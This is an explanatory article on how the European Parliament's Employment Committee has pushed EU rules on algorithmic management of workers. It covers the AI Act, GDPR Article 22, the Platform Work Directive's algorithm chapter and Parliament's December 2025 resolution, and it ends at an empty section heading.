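# The European Parliament's Employment Committee and the push to regulate algorithmic management

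## What is the Employment Committee, and what can it do about software that manages workers?

The Committee on Employment and Social Affairs (EMPL) is the part of the European Parliament that deals with labour law. (The European Commission's employment department is a separate body with the same abbreviation.) Since the start of the decade, the committee's members have tried to bring software that directs, monitors and evaluates workers under EU labour law. But with few exceptions, only the Commission, the EU's executive, may propose a law, and Parliament must then agree on the text with the Council, where ministers of the 27 member governments sit. If the committee wants a law that nobody has proposed, it therefore has to rely mostly on persuasion.

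### What counts as algorithmic management

Algorithmic management is the use of automated systems to monitor workers, or to make or support decisions about them. In an insurance office, for example, software might count the claims each handler closes, measure the time between them, and combine both into a score that a manager consults before setting bonuses. In a warehouse, a handheld scanner might show a picker the next shelf, time the walk there, and alert a supervisor when the picker falls below the hourly target. Both are algorithmic management even if a person makes the final decision, because the definition includes systems that only support decisions.

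Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, summarises a Commission study of March 2025 that found algorithmic management tools in recruitment, scheduling, surveillance, evaluation, training, pay and dismissal, and also in "nudging", where software suggests how to complete a task. EMPL's draft report of June 2025 covered solo self-employed people as well as employees, and its list of relevant decisions included those on safety, access to training and contractual status.

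None of this needs artificial intelligence. The warehouse alert could follow one rule, which sends a message if picks per hour fall below a threshold of 100 that a person typed in. EMPL members have distinguished algorithmic management from AI. The European Parliament's *MEPs call for new rules on the use of algorithmic management*, a press release on the committee's recommendations, describes rules for algorithmic tools "including certain" AI tools.

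The distinction matters legally because the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI systems, excludes software that only executes rules written by people. A scanner with a fixed threshold can fall outside the Act, while a machine-learning model that ranks the same pickers by predicted output is covered, even though the pickers might not notice any difference.

### Who sits on the committee and who does the drafting

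The Employment Committee (EMPL) has 60 members. In *Chair's Welcome Words*, Andersson describes a remit that covers working conditions, social security, vocational training, health and safety at work, and discrimination in the labour market. The list does not include regulating AI as a product.

Li Andersson, a former Finnish education minister from The Left group, chairs the committee. Its members elected her by acclamation on 23 July 2024 (Agence Europe, *Li Andersson takes over as head of European Parliament’s Committee on Employment*), and the European Parliament's *Li Andersson* page still listed her as chair in August 2026. A month after her election, she told Euronews (2024) that the EU needed to keep up with the effects of AI in the workplace. Chairs serve for two and a half years, so the next election for the post is due in early 2027.

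The chair runs the meetings, but a rapporteur drafts the text. For each file, one political group gets the job and names one of its members. Every other group can name a shadow rapporteur to follow the file and negotiate amendments. No group has a majority, so a rapporteur who ignores the shadows is likely to lose the vote. If the file is a proposed law, the rapporteur and shadows then join the trilogue, the closed talks in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle the final wording.

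### How EMPL can influence a law

The committee has most power when it leads on a Commission proposal, because it then writes Parliament's version and supplies the negotiators. On the minimum wage directive, for example, the joint rapporteurs were Dennis Radtke, a German from the centre-right European People's Party, and Agnes Jongerius, a Dutch social democrat. The draft they presented in April 2021 already changed the Commission's text substantially. Agence Europe's *Minimum wage, MEPs welcome Mr Radtke and Ms Jongerius’ draft report* reported that members of Parliament (MEPs) and shadow rapporteurs mostly welcomed it, apart from the Swedes, who objected to having any EU directive on wages. In November the committee backed the text by 37 votes to 10, with 7 abstentions. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs significantly increase ambition of minimum wage directive*, the result considerably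 strengthened the Commission's provisions. The committee also led on the Platform Work Directive, which covers people who work through digital labour platforms.

When another committee leads, EMPL can at most send an opinion, a list of suggestions that the lead committee votes on and can reject.

EMPL can also act without a legislative proposal by drafting an own-initiative report, which states Parliament's view but is not binding. Other committees can write such reports on AI at work too. In 2022 a temporary special committee on AI, known as AIDA, called for legislation on the subject in an own-initiative report by the German conservative Axel Voss. The committee passed the draft by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. UNI Europa, a federation of service-sector unions, reported the vote with approval in *AIDA Committee calls for legislative initiative on AI at work*.

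A legislative initiative is the more formal version. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Parliament can request that the Commission propose a law. The steps are these:

1. EMPL votes on a report containing the request, often with a draft directive attached.
2. The full Parliament votes. The request needs a majority of all Members, 361 of 720, rather than a majority of those voting, so an abstention or an empty seat has the same effect as a vote against.
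3. The Commission has three months to answer.
4. If it agrees, it tables a proposal within twelve months or puts one in its next annual work programme. If it refuses, it has to give its reasons.

The treaty only requires the Commission to give its reasons if it refuses Parliament's request. The deadlines come from an agreement between Parliament and the Commission. Parliament has no legal means of forcing the Commission to make a proposal, though it can make a refusal embarrassing.

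### What happened to the right to disconnect

EMPL had earlier drafted a legislative initiative on the right to disconnect, which is workers' right to switch off work devices outside working time without suffering for it. Parliament adopted the initiative in January 2021, asking for a directive that would cover all workers in all sectors, public and private, with effective enforcement. The vote was 472 to 126, with 83 abstentions. The request needed 353 votes, a majority of Parliament's 705 seats at the time.

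The Commission encouraged the social partners (the EU-level union and employer organisations that it must consult before proposing social legislation) to look for a solution first. The Council can turn an agreement between the social partners into binding law, which was a decent argument for waiting. The two sides opened talks on telework and the right to disconnect in 2022, but the talks collapsed in November 2023.

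The Commission then consulted the two sides, in April 2024 on whether the EU should act and in July 2025 on what a measure might contain. Telework has since appeared in the plans for the Quality Jobs Act, a wider Commission initiative on working conditions. Pape reports in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a 2026 briefing for MEPs, that the Commission is considering whether to extend an existing directive on workplace safety to people who work off the premises, and how far to include telework and digital tools. That would fall well short of a right to switch off. The Commission was still consulting on additional measures, according to its *Future of Work in Europe* page as it stood on 5 December 2026.

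Nearly six years after a large majority asked for a directive, the Commission has not proposed one. The request did keep the subject under discussion, and it seems to have led to some of the later consultations. But a successful Article 225 vote is weak evidence that a law is coming. That also applies to Parliament's resolution of 17 December 2025 on algorithmic management, which used the same procedure. The later request did have one advantage, because Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had already assigned an initiative on the subject to the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, in September 2024, as Inside Privacy notes.

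### EMPL's opinion on AI, and a law made without one

The committee's most detailed early text on workplace AI is an opinion of 7 September 2020, which appears in a European Parliament (2020) report on the ethics of AI. Lina Gálvez Muñoz, a Spanish social democrat, drafted it for the Legal Affairs Committee, which was preparing a legislative initiative. EMPL adopted the opinion by 46 votes to 6, with 1 abstention; all six opponents came from the far-right Identity and Democracy group. Parliament passed the resulting Legal Affairs resolution by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). The Commission cited that resolution in the preamble to its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act.

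EMPL's formal influence on the AI Act can't be traced much further than this, because the committee gave no opinion on the act. The committees for the internal market and for civil liberties led jointly. The report of the European Parliament (2023) on the proposal contains opinions from the committees for industry, culture, legal affairs, environment and transport, and its procedure page does not list EMPL among the committees asked for one. When Parliament came to amend the act, it asked five committees for opinions, including transport but not EMPL, according to the procedure page in the report of the European Parliament (2026). The most likely explanation is that the Commission framed the AI Act as internal market legislation, close to product safety law, and committees get files according to their remits. As a result, most of the EU's rules on AI at work took shape in committees that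 mainly deal with other subjects.

It is possible to set the 2020 opinion beside the final AI Act and see what appears in both.

- EMPL wanted employers to inform applicants and workers in writing when they use AI in recruitment and other personnel decisions, and to explain how to request a human review that could reverse an automated decision. The act requires notice for high-risk systems. It contains no right to have a person re-examine the decision.
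- EMPL wanted employers to consult workers and their representatives from the start of the decision-making. The Commission's original proposal had nothing on this. Parliament's lead committees added a duty to consult in 2023, as the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reported in ETUC's *MEPs leave workers’ rights loophole in AI Act*. By the end of the trilogue it had shrunk to a duty to inform.
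- EMPL wanted a risk assessment before deployment, covering working conditions as well as fundamental rights. The final act does require some users of high-risk AI to assess the impact on fundamental rights, but mostly public bodies and companies that provide public services. An ordinary private employer usually escapes.
- EMPL declared that workers own the data collected about them at work, even after they leave the job. Nothing in the act corresponds to this.
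- EMPL wanted AI legislation to leave the right to strike and to bargain collectively untouched. The act's preamble has a passage to that effect.

On the last item, the 2023 report uses nearly the same words as the opinion, probably because both use a stock formula. EU lawmakers had already put it into the revised rules on posted workers in 2018, and it is close to boilerplate in social legislation. None of the overlaps proves that EMPL had any influence, and unions were pressing many of the same points on the lead committees directly.

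### What the AI Act gives workers

The act sorts AI systems by risk and classes many of those used in employment as high-risk. These are systems used to recruit and select people, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. A system that performs only a narrow procedural task can fall outside the high-risk class, unless it profiles people. The insurance office's score would very likely count as high-risk if a machine-learning model produced it.

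Most of the resulting duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system. The employer is normally the "deployer", the act's word for a professional user, and has fewer duties. Pape describes only two: to inform workers before using a high-risk system, and to ensure human oversight, meaning continuing supervision by people able and authorised to overrule the system. The act goes slightly further, giving anyone significantly harmed by a high-risk system's output, including workers, a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. But it gives workers very few rights specifically as workers, a concern recorded in the Commission's own 2025 study, according to Inside Privacy.

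The act goes furthest on emotions, banning AI systems that infer them in people at work, except for medical and safety purposes. The ban doesn't cover detecting physical states such as fatigue, so a lorry driver's cab may have a camera that detects drowsiness. In its guidelines of February 2025, the Commission also confined the ban to systems that use biometric data such as faces and voices, so software that rates the mood of an employee's emails falls outside it.

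The AI Act provision most useful to EMPL may be the one that leaves the EU and its member states free to adopt rules more favourable to workers where employers use AI, and allows collective agreements to do the same, though it protects nobody directly. In the 2023 report, Parliament had wanted the preamble to add that nothing should prevent the Commission from proposing specific legislation on workers affected by AI. Employer organisations would struggle to argue that the act rules out a further law, though they can still argue that one would be unwise or redundant.

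### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The ban on inferring emotions has applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk rules were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but did not because the act was amended first. The Commission had proposed the amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025 to simplify the act. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) dates Parliament's negotiating position to 26 March, the trilogue deal to 7 May and Parliament's final approval to 16 June. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

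The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The sixteen-month delay also covers employers' duties, so a company that installs a high-risk scoring system in spring 2027 will not have to notify its staff under the AI Act until that December, although national law or a collective agreement may require it sooner. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists other changes, including new prohibitions and a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which could help an employer check a recruitment tool for discrimination.

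Unions also objected to how the Omnibus treated machinery. It took machines and their AI safety components out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules, and gave the Commission until August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into machinery law. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, use the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. They write for ETUC and are not neutral, but they concede that the old arrangement was imperfect and that manufacturers can rely on AI Act standards in the meantime. They object that a standard can show how to meet a legal requirement but cannot replace one. The dispute is more about machine safety than management, but it gave unions another reason to want dedicated legislation on AI at work. After Parliament's March vote, industriAll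 Europe, a federation of manufacturing unions, said the case for such legislation had become stronger.

### What data protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018, whether or not the software involved counts as AI. It therefore covers the warehouse scanner with the hand-typed threshold if the scanner's data relate to an identifiable picker. Employers need a legal ground for collecting the data and must tell people what they collect and why. Pape considers the regulation open to interpretation on whether, and under what conditions, it allows certain forms of employee monitoring.

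Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as dismissal. There are exceptions, for instance where the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented, but in those cases the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. This is the closest thing in general EU law to the human review that EMPL asked for in 2020.

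Article 22 applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. An employer cannot avoid it by having someone click "approve" on whatever the software produces, because the person at the end of the process must have real discretion, as ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* explains. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice went further and treated a credit score as an automated decision in its own right where a lender draws strongly on it. In 2025 the Court added that people must receive useful information about the logic of such decisions. But Article 22 still does not cover a tool that gives a score to a hiring panel with real power to disregard it.

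In the warehouse, Article 22 applies if the system dismisses a picker after three alerts, but not if a supervisor reads the alerts, talks to the picker and then decides. The case is less clear when a supervisor receives two hundred alerts a week and confirms nearly all of them. Somebody then has to establish, case by case, how much discretion the supervisor actually exercised.

Article 22 also does not require the hourly target to be reasonable. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that a system can comply with all data protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets, unfair schedules and excessive pressure. The closest existing EU rule is employers' general duty, dating from 1989, to protect health and safety in every aspect of work, but it sets no limit on the pace of work enforced through a scanner.

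## What did the committee win for platform workers?

Platform workers get work through an app or website that assigns their tasks and often sets their pay. Couriers and ride-hailing drivers are the best-known examples, but the model has spread to cleaning, care work and translation (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Platforms usually treat these workers as self-employed, which leaves them without a minimum wage, sick pay or paid leave. EMPL led Parliament's work on the directive that was meant to change this.

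### The 2021 report

The committee began with an own-initiative report by Sylvie Brunet, a French member of the liberal Renew group, which it adopted on 14 July 2021 by 44 votes to 2, with 8 abstentions. Most of the political argument was about employment status, according to Agence Europe's *Digital platforms, MEPs call for legislative initiative*. In the report, the committee asked for a rebuttable presumption of employment, under which a court hearing a dispute would assume that the worker is an employee unless the platform proved otherwise. Members did not want to automatically classify every platform worker as an employee, and they also rejected a third status between employee and self-employed.

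The European Parliament's *Fair working conditions, rights and social protection for platform workers* (2021) calls for platforms to explain how they assign tasks, rate workers, set prices and deactivate accounts, and to discuss all this with workers' representatives. It also calls for human oversight throughout, and for workers to be able to contest algorithmic decisions and to receive reasons before a platform suspends them. Some committee members had wanted platforms and workers to manage the algorithms jointly, but the majority refused. Brunet defended the refusal by calling algorithms "the DNA of these platforms".

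The full Parliament adopted the report in September by 524 votes to 39, with 124 abstentions. It left the text unchanged, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls for ambitious EU legislative initiative*. The Commission proposed a directive on 9 December.

In its formal reply to Parliament, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on fair working conditions* (2021), the European Commission maintained that it had already addressed the recommendations. Much of its proposal does match them, including the rebuttable presumption, the absence of a third status, information about algorithms, human review of significant decisions and consultation on new systems. But the Commission declined to include data portability, which would let workers take their data to another platform, because it thought this went beyond labour law.

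The overlap doesn't show that the committee caused the proposal. The European Parliament's *Fair and equal social protection for riders, drivers and other platform workers* acknowledges that the Commission had promised an initiative by the end of 2021 before EMPL voted. The Commission was also already consulting the social partners, who chose not to negotiate. Brunet's report probably mattered more as evidence that a directive would have a large majority in Parliament.

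### What EMPL changed in the Commission's proposal

The Commission's text, available from the Council of the EU, made the presumption depend on five signs of control. A platform had to meet at least two of them:

- it sets the pay or caps it;
- it imposes binding rules on appearance, conduct or how to do the work;
- it supervises the work or checks its quality, including electronically;
- it restricts the freedom to choose hours, refuse tasks or send a substitute;
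- it restricts work for other clients.

A delivery app that fixes the fee for each order and cuts the shifts of couriers who refuse orders would meet two criteria. The weakness is that a platform could rewrite its terms to meet only one.

Elisabetta Gualmini, the Italian social democrat who became rapporteur, removed the test for triggering the presumption of employment. Under her text, workers who thought they were falsely self-employed could invoke the presumption directly, as could a union or a national authority. Signs such as fixed pay, ratings and supervision remained only as an optional list for deciding whether the platform had disproved employment. In return, Gualmini conceded that national definitions of an employee would still decide the outcome, according to Agence Europe's *Digital platform workers*. Unions had lobbied for a presumption without criteria, and ETUC (2022) welcomed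 the one in her first draft.

The two texts were closer on algorithms. The Commission already wanted platforms to have staff who monitored the effects of automated decisions and could override them. EMPL wanted to stop automated systems from taking important decisions and to require human oversight of every decision that significantly affects working conditions. In its report, EMPL also asked platforms to evaluate whether their systems reproduced gender, racial and other social biases, according to Parltrack's *2021/0414(COD) Improving working conditions of persons working through digital labour platforms*.

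The committee adopted this negotiating mandate on 12 December 2022 by 41 votes to 12. A mandate normally takes effect unless enough members object, but more than 90 MEPs demanded a vote of the full Parliament. Parliament confirmed the mandate on 2 February 2023 by 376 to 212, with 15 abstentions. The opponents included 90 members of the European People's Party, 39 from Renew and 51 from the conservative ECR group, according to Agence Europe's *Digital platform workers, European Parliament ready to negotiate with EU Council*. Gualmini complained that platforms had pressed MEPs until the last day to reject her report. The 376 votes were a much narrower base for negotiating with governments than the 524 for Brunet's report.

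### Two blocked deals

The Council did not agree on its position until June 2023, according to the timeline in WageIndicator's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2024). Governments wanted a stricter test than the Commission's, requiring at least three of seven criteria to be met. Parliament wanted no criteria, so when the trilogues began, it and the Council were further from each other than either was from the Commission.

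On 13 December 2023 the negotiators agreed on two criteria out of five, close to the original proposal. Nine days later Spain, then chairing the Council, found that the deal had no majority among member states. France was among the governments that objected.

Belgium took over the Council presidency in January 2024 and reached a deal on 8 February that dropped the EU-wide criteria and left each state to design its own presumption. France, Germany, Estonia and Greece still withheld their support. In the Council, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, and a blocking minority needs at least four governments representing more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. These four had just enough to block the deal, but only if they all held out. On 11 March Estonia and Greece changed sides, and the text passed without the support of France and Germany.

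EMPL endorsed the deal later that month. Parliament adopted it on 24 April by 554 votes to 56, with 24 abstentions (European Parliament, 2024). When the Council formally adopted the directive on 14 October 2024, no government voted against it and only Germany abstained, according to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026), a personal blog.

Parliament won on the criteria, at least formally. Under the final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the presumption applies where facts indicate "direction and control". But national law determines what counts as direction and control, so governments kept the power to set the threshold. The Commission had also wanted tax authorities and social protection bodies to be able to rely on the presumption, but governments won an exemption for tax, social security and criminal proceedings unless a state chooses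 otherwise.

Antonio Aloisi and Valerio De Stefano, two labour lawyers, judged the result weaker than Parliament's version but more effective than the Commission's or the Council's. In Social Europe's *'Gig' workers in Europe*, they argue that an open definition is harder to game than a fixed list. That seems right where labour inspectors are determined. They concede that a government sympathetic to the platforms can also use that openness to make the presumption hard to trigger.

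### Why the algorithm chapter survived

Aloisi and De Stefano call the chapter on algorithmic management "uncontroversial", and the public record is consistent with that. When talks among governments resumed in early 2023, the Swedish chair's discussion paper focused on the two articles about employment status. Agence Europe quoted the industry group Delivery Platforms Europe after both of Parliament's votes, and both times the group's complaints were about self-employment.

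The most likely reason is money. Employee status brings a minimum wage, paid leave and social contributions, while explaining a suspension takes some staff time. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Spanish authorities are seeking about €450 million in contributions and fines from the delivery company Glovo. The chapter also never threatened the platforms' control of their software, because EMPL's majority had rejected joint management in 2021.

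The legal design of the European Parliament and Council's directive also helped. Its preamble cites two legal bases of equal rank, labour law and data protection. Data protection covers people regardless of their contract, so governments could accept new rights for the self-employed without changing their definition of an employee. Many of the rules also extend ideas already in the GDPR.

### What Articles 7 to 15 require

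The chapter covers automated systems that monitor people, and those that take or support decisions significantly affecting them, whether or not they use AI.

Article 7 bans certain uses of personal data from the start of recruitment. Platforms may not process data on a person's emotional or psychological state or on private conversations, and may not collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work. They may not predict whether someone will join a union or strike, or infer traits such as health, ethnic origin or migration status. They may not identify someone by searching a biometric database, although it seems they may still check a courier's selfie against that courier's own stored photo. The emotion ban is wider than the AI Act's because it is not limited to biometric data. But the final article omits the Commission draft's general ban on processing data not strictly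 necessary for the contract.

Under Article 8, platforms must always treat these systems as high-risk under the GDPR, assess their impact on data protection and give the assessment to workers' representatives. Article 9 requires written information on what a system monitors, which decisions it takes or supports, its main parameters and their relative importance, and the grounds for suspending an account. People must receive this information by their first working day, before changes that affect their working conditions, and on request. The final law also lets them take their ratings to another platform, which the Commission had refused in 2021.

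Article 10, on human oversight, requires platforms to evaluate the effects of individual automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. The overseers must have the authority to override the system and protection against dismissal for doing so. If they find a high risk of discrimination, the platform must act, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off. As an example of what they might find, Simet and Bacciarelli report that a Bologna court held in 2020 that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced access to shifts for riders who had missed work, even because they were ill or on strike.

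EMPL's demand for human decisions survived only in part. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or any other decision that is equally detrimental. Software can still set the price of a delivery or choose which courier gets it. After a decision, Article 11 gives people the right to an explanation and to human review.

Article 12 requires platforms to assess risks to health and safety and forbids them to use automated systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers. Articles 13 and 14 apply when a platform introduces new systems or substantially changes existing ones. The platform must consult workers' representatives, who can bring in an expert. It must pay for the expert if it has more than 250 workers in the country; the Commission had proposed a threshold of 500. Where there are no representatives, the platform only has to inform workers, while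 the Commission's draft would have required it to consult them directly.

Self-employed people get most of the data rights and none of the rights in labour law:

| Articles | Subject | Do they cover the self-employed? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Banned data processing | Yes |
| 8 | Impact assessment | Yes |
| 9 | Information about systems | Yes |
| 10 | Human oversight | Yes |
| 11 | Explanation and human review | Yes, except "business users" |
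| 12 | Health and safety | No |
| 13–14 | Consultation and information on new systems | No |
| 15 | Powers of their representatives | Only on data protection |

The exception for business users comes from the Commission's draft. Business users are people who offer services to consumers through an online platform in a commercial or professional capacity, and a separate 2019 regulation was supposed to protect them. A self-employed driver who sells rides directly to passengers might count as a business user and lose the right to human review, even though the law is about drivers and couriers.

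### How a suspended courier could use these rights

Suppose a self-employed courier delivers meals for an app and is not a business user. On her first day she receives a document stating that the app tracks her location and can suspend her for suspected food theft. On 1 March her phone stays in one place for 25 minutes during a delivery, and the system flags a theft.

The software may recommend suspending a worker, but a person has to decide. The platform must give the worker written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. She can then speak to a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the case and explain, for example, that her bicycle had a puncture.

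If that doesn't help, she can request a review, and the platform must send a substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the suspension infringed her rights, the platform must reverse it or, if that is impossible, compensate her. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, such as changing the rule that treats a stationary phone as a sign of theft.

A platform's deadline for correcting an unlawful decision can fall before its deadline for replying to the worker's request for a review. The platform has two weeks from the request to reply, but the two weeks for the correction run from the decision. If a worker asks on 10 March for a review of a decision made on 1 March, the correction is due by 15 March and the reply by 24 March.

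If the platform stands by its decision, the worker can go to court or another dispute body, and a union can act for her where national law allows. The court can order the platform to disclose evidence, including confidential information about the system. Data protection authorities can impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These rights are considerable for someone without an employment contract, but they have gaps. The chapter doesn't require the platform to keep her account open during the review or to have a different person conduct it. It also sets no minimum for how carefully the first person must examine the case, so rubber-stamping is as much a risk here as in the warehouse. Mistaken suspensions do not seem to be rare. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli cite,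 nearly a third reported at least one deactivation by an algorithm, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared. Texas is outside the EU and Human Rights Watch campaigns on the issue, but the apps work in much the same way in both places.

### A precedent for platforms only

The European Parliament's *Platform Work* describes the directive as the first EU regulation of algorithmic management and AI in the workplace. The directive gives anyone who wants a wider law definitions and procedures that governments have already accepted. Parltrack's *131 Amendments of Kim VAN SPARRENTAK related to 2021/0414(COD)* shows that van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, tried to go further in 2022 with an amendment adding "algorithmic management of work" to the directive's title, but the final title mentions only platform work.

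The rules therefore cover only digital labour platforms, which are services that organise paid work by individuals at a customer's request, at least partly online, and use automated monitoring or decision-making. An ordinary warehouse or insurance office falls outside the definition, even if its software is just as intrusive. Aloisi and De Stefano found it startling that platform workers could have stronger data rights than employees in conventional jobs, and suggested that the directive might serve as a "pilot" for a broader law. However, hardly anyone has yet seen the directive in operation, which seriously limits its value as a pilot.

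### Four countries on time

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten other states had finished consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the requirements.

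*Travailleurs des plateformes* (Boursorama, 2026) reports that France's labour minister, Jean-Pierre Farandou, said on 11 September that the country would miss the deadline and would struggle to finish before the presidential term ends in spring 2027. By Simet and Bacciarelli's count, Germany and Denmark were among eight countries that had not published a draft. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's state governments, had called for a bill before the deadline. The Bundesrat also suggested making food delivery platforms employ their couriers directly instead of through subcontractors.

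Opposition in the Council does not fully explain the lateness. France and Germany had refused to back the deal, but Estonia had also held out until March 2024, and it met the deadline. Poland missed it although it was not part of the final blocking minority.

On the day of the deadline, Commissioner Mînzatu urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take late states to the EU's Court of Justice, though such cases usually take years. In 2025, the court fined Germany €34 million for delays with a whistleblower directive.

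In the meantime, a courier in Paris generally can't enforce the directive against a platform, because directives bind states rather than private companies. French courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. The GDPR also still applies, and it can be powerful where a platform leaves the whole decision to software. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems, although the Netherlands was not one of the four countries that transposed the directive on time.

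## What does Parliament's 2025 resolution ask for, and what evidence supports it?

On 17 December 2025 Parliament asked the Commission to give workers in ordinary workplaces much of the protection that the Platform Work Directive gives couriers and drivers. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) is the resolution containing this request. Its rapporteur was Andrzej Buła, a Polish member of the European People's Party. An annex makes eleven recommendations on what a law should contain, which depend on the Commission first assessing the likely impact, including on competitiveness and small firms, and then deciding to propose a law.

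### What the law would contain

The law would cover every worker and employer in the EU, and agency workers would have the same protection as direct employees. Parliament took its definition of algorithmic management from the Platform Work Directive, so the law would apply whether or not a system uses AI.

Employers would have to tell workers and their representatives in writing about the algorithmic management systems they use or plan to use. The notice would cover each system's purpose, the decisions it takes or supports, its effect on working conditions, the data it collects and who receives that data, and the arrangements for human oversight and training. Workers would get this notice at the same times as platform workers do, starting with the first working day. Job applicants would learn about automated decision-making when they apply.

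Platform workers get more than this in one respect. Platforms must disclose the main parameters of their systems and the relative importance of each, while Parliament asked for a "general description" limited to what workers need to do their jobs, understand the system's influence and exercise their rights. An insurance company could tell its claims handlers that speed affects their score without telling them that it counts for 70 per cent. However, the last recommendation calls for protection at least equal to existing EU law, including the Platform Work Directive, so the Commission could interpret the request as including the stricter duty.

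Parliament wants employers to consult workers' representatives about a new system or an update that directly affects pay, evaluation, tasks, working arrangements or hours. This would happen under a 2002 directive on informing and consulting employees. Consultation under that directive aims at an agreement, but the employer can go ahead without one. The directive also exempts small employers, because each member state applies it either to companies with at least 50 employees or to workplaces with at least 20. Parliament did not ask for lower thresholds.

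Employers would not be allowed to process:

- data on emotional, psychological or neurological states or cognitive activity, or biometric data;
- private communications, unless the law requires it or someone's vital interests are at stake;
- data on workers who are off duty or in private spaces, or location data beyond what the task strictly requires;
- data for predicting whether workers will organise, bargain or take collective action;
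- health, ethnic origin, union membership and the GDPR's other sensitive categories, including inferences about them.

Some of these bans probably go further than Parliament intended. They have no general exception for safety, so they seem to rule out cameras that detect drowsiness in lorry drivers, which the AI Act allows. Read literally, the ban on health data would stop a personnel system from recording sick leave. The Commission would have to narrow the wording.

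Employers would also have to include algorithmic management in their health and safety assessments, covering accidents, ergonomic and psychosocial risks, and "undue pressure". Labour inspectorates would supervise the systems and could demand information about them, while data protection authorities would monitor the use of data. Workers who exercise their rights would be protected from retaliation and have access to evidence in court. Parliament did not specify any fines.

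Governments could not use the law to justify lowering national protection, and they and social partners could set stronger protections. In Germany, employers already need their works council's agreement before they introduce technology that monitors staff, and works councils would keep that power.

### Which decisions a person must take

Parliament wants human oversight of every decision these systems make or support, but it would require a person to make the decision only in some cases.

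| Decision | Must a person take it? | Explanation on request? | Human review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Yes | Unclear for applicants | Yes |
| Dismissal, renewal or non-renewal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay change or disciplinary action | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tasks, working hours, performance score | No | Yes | If workers believe it infringed their rights |

Under the rules Parliament requested, a picker given the heaviest aisle three days in a row could demand an explanation, but the software could keep assigning the aisles. The picker could request a review only if they believed the assignment infringed a right. If the review confirmed this, the employer would have to remedy it, including through adequate compensation and, where appropriate, by changing the system or switching it off. Workers or their representatives could also request a review of a whole system if they had a justified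 concern about bias, faults or risks to health.

A person has to decide on a dismissal or pay rise, but software could produce the performance score by itself, and that score could largely determine the decision.

### How the text changed between June and December

Buła had started with something closer to a finished law. His report of June 2025, in French the European Parliament's *La numérisation, l’intelligence artificielle et la gestion algorithmique au travail* (2025), had a complete draft directive attached. It covered the solo self-employed, meaning people who work for themselves without staff, and put duties on the businesses that buy their services. Buła argued that about 20 million people, nearly 10 per cent of the EU workforce, faced automated decisions without full social protection. (The footnote for this figure links to a Eurostat page with a ChatGPT tracking tag, so someone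 probably found it with a chatbot.)

The adopted text no longer covers the solo self-employed. This change seems to have happened in the committee, because in the European Parliament's press release Buła described the committee's November version as rules for "a relationship between an employer and an employee". The legal basis does not explain the change, because it is the same as the Platform Work Directive's. Under the resolution, a self-employed loss adjuster whom an insurer scores with software would get no protection unless the adjuster could show that they were really an employee.

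The text became stricter for employees. The June draft said that hiring, dismissal, renewal and pay changes must not rest "solely" on algorithmic management, and the committee added discipline to the list. The final text says that a human being should "always" take these decisions, though the draft already required a human supervisor to make the final decision. The additions on compensation, retaliation, job applicants and biometric data probably matter more than this change in wording.

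Small firms gained some general assurances. The draft directive had no relief based on size, apart from the thresholds it inherited from the 2002 directive. The final text says that the burden on employers should fit their size and resources, the technology and the risk, and it promises small firms guidance and support. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a paper by the German digital industry association Bitkom, says the committee's version already asked for the competitiveness and small-firm test. But nobody is exempt from the duties on information, oversight and review. A bakery that uses a program to plan its six employees' shifts would still have to give them written notice and explain a Saturday shift on request.

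The full Parliament also removed the word "legislative" from the request for a proposal, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Parliament called on European Commission for a ‘proposal’*.

### A warehouse picker with a low score

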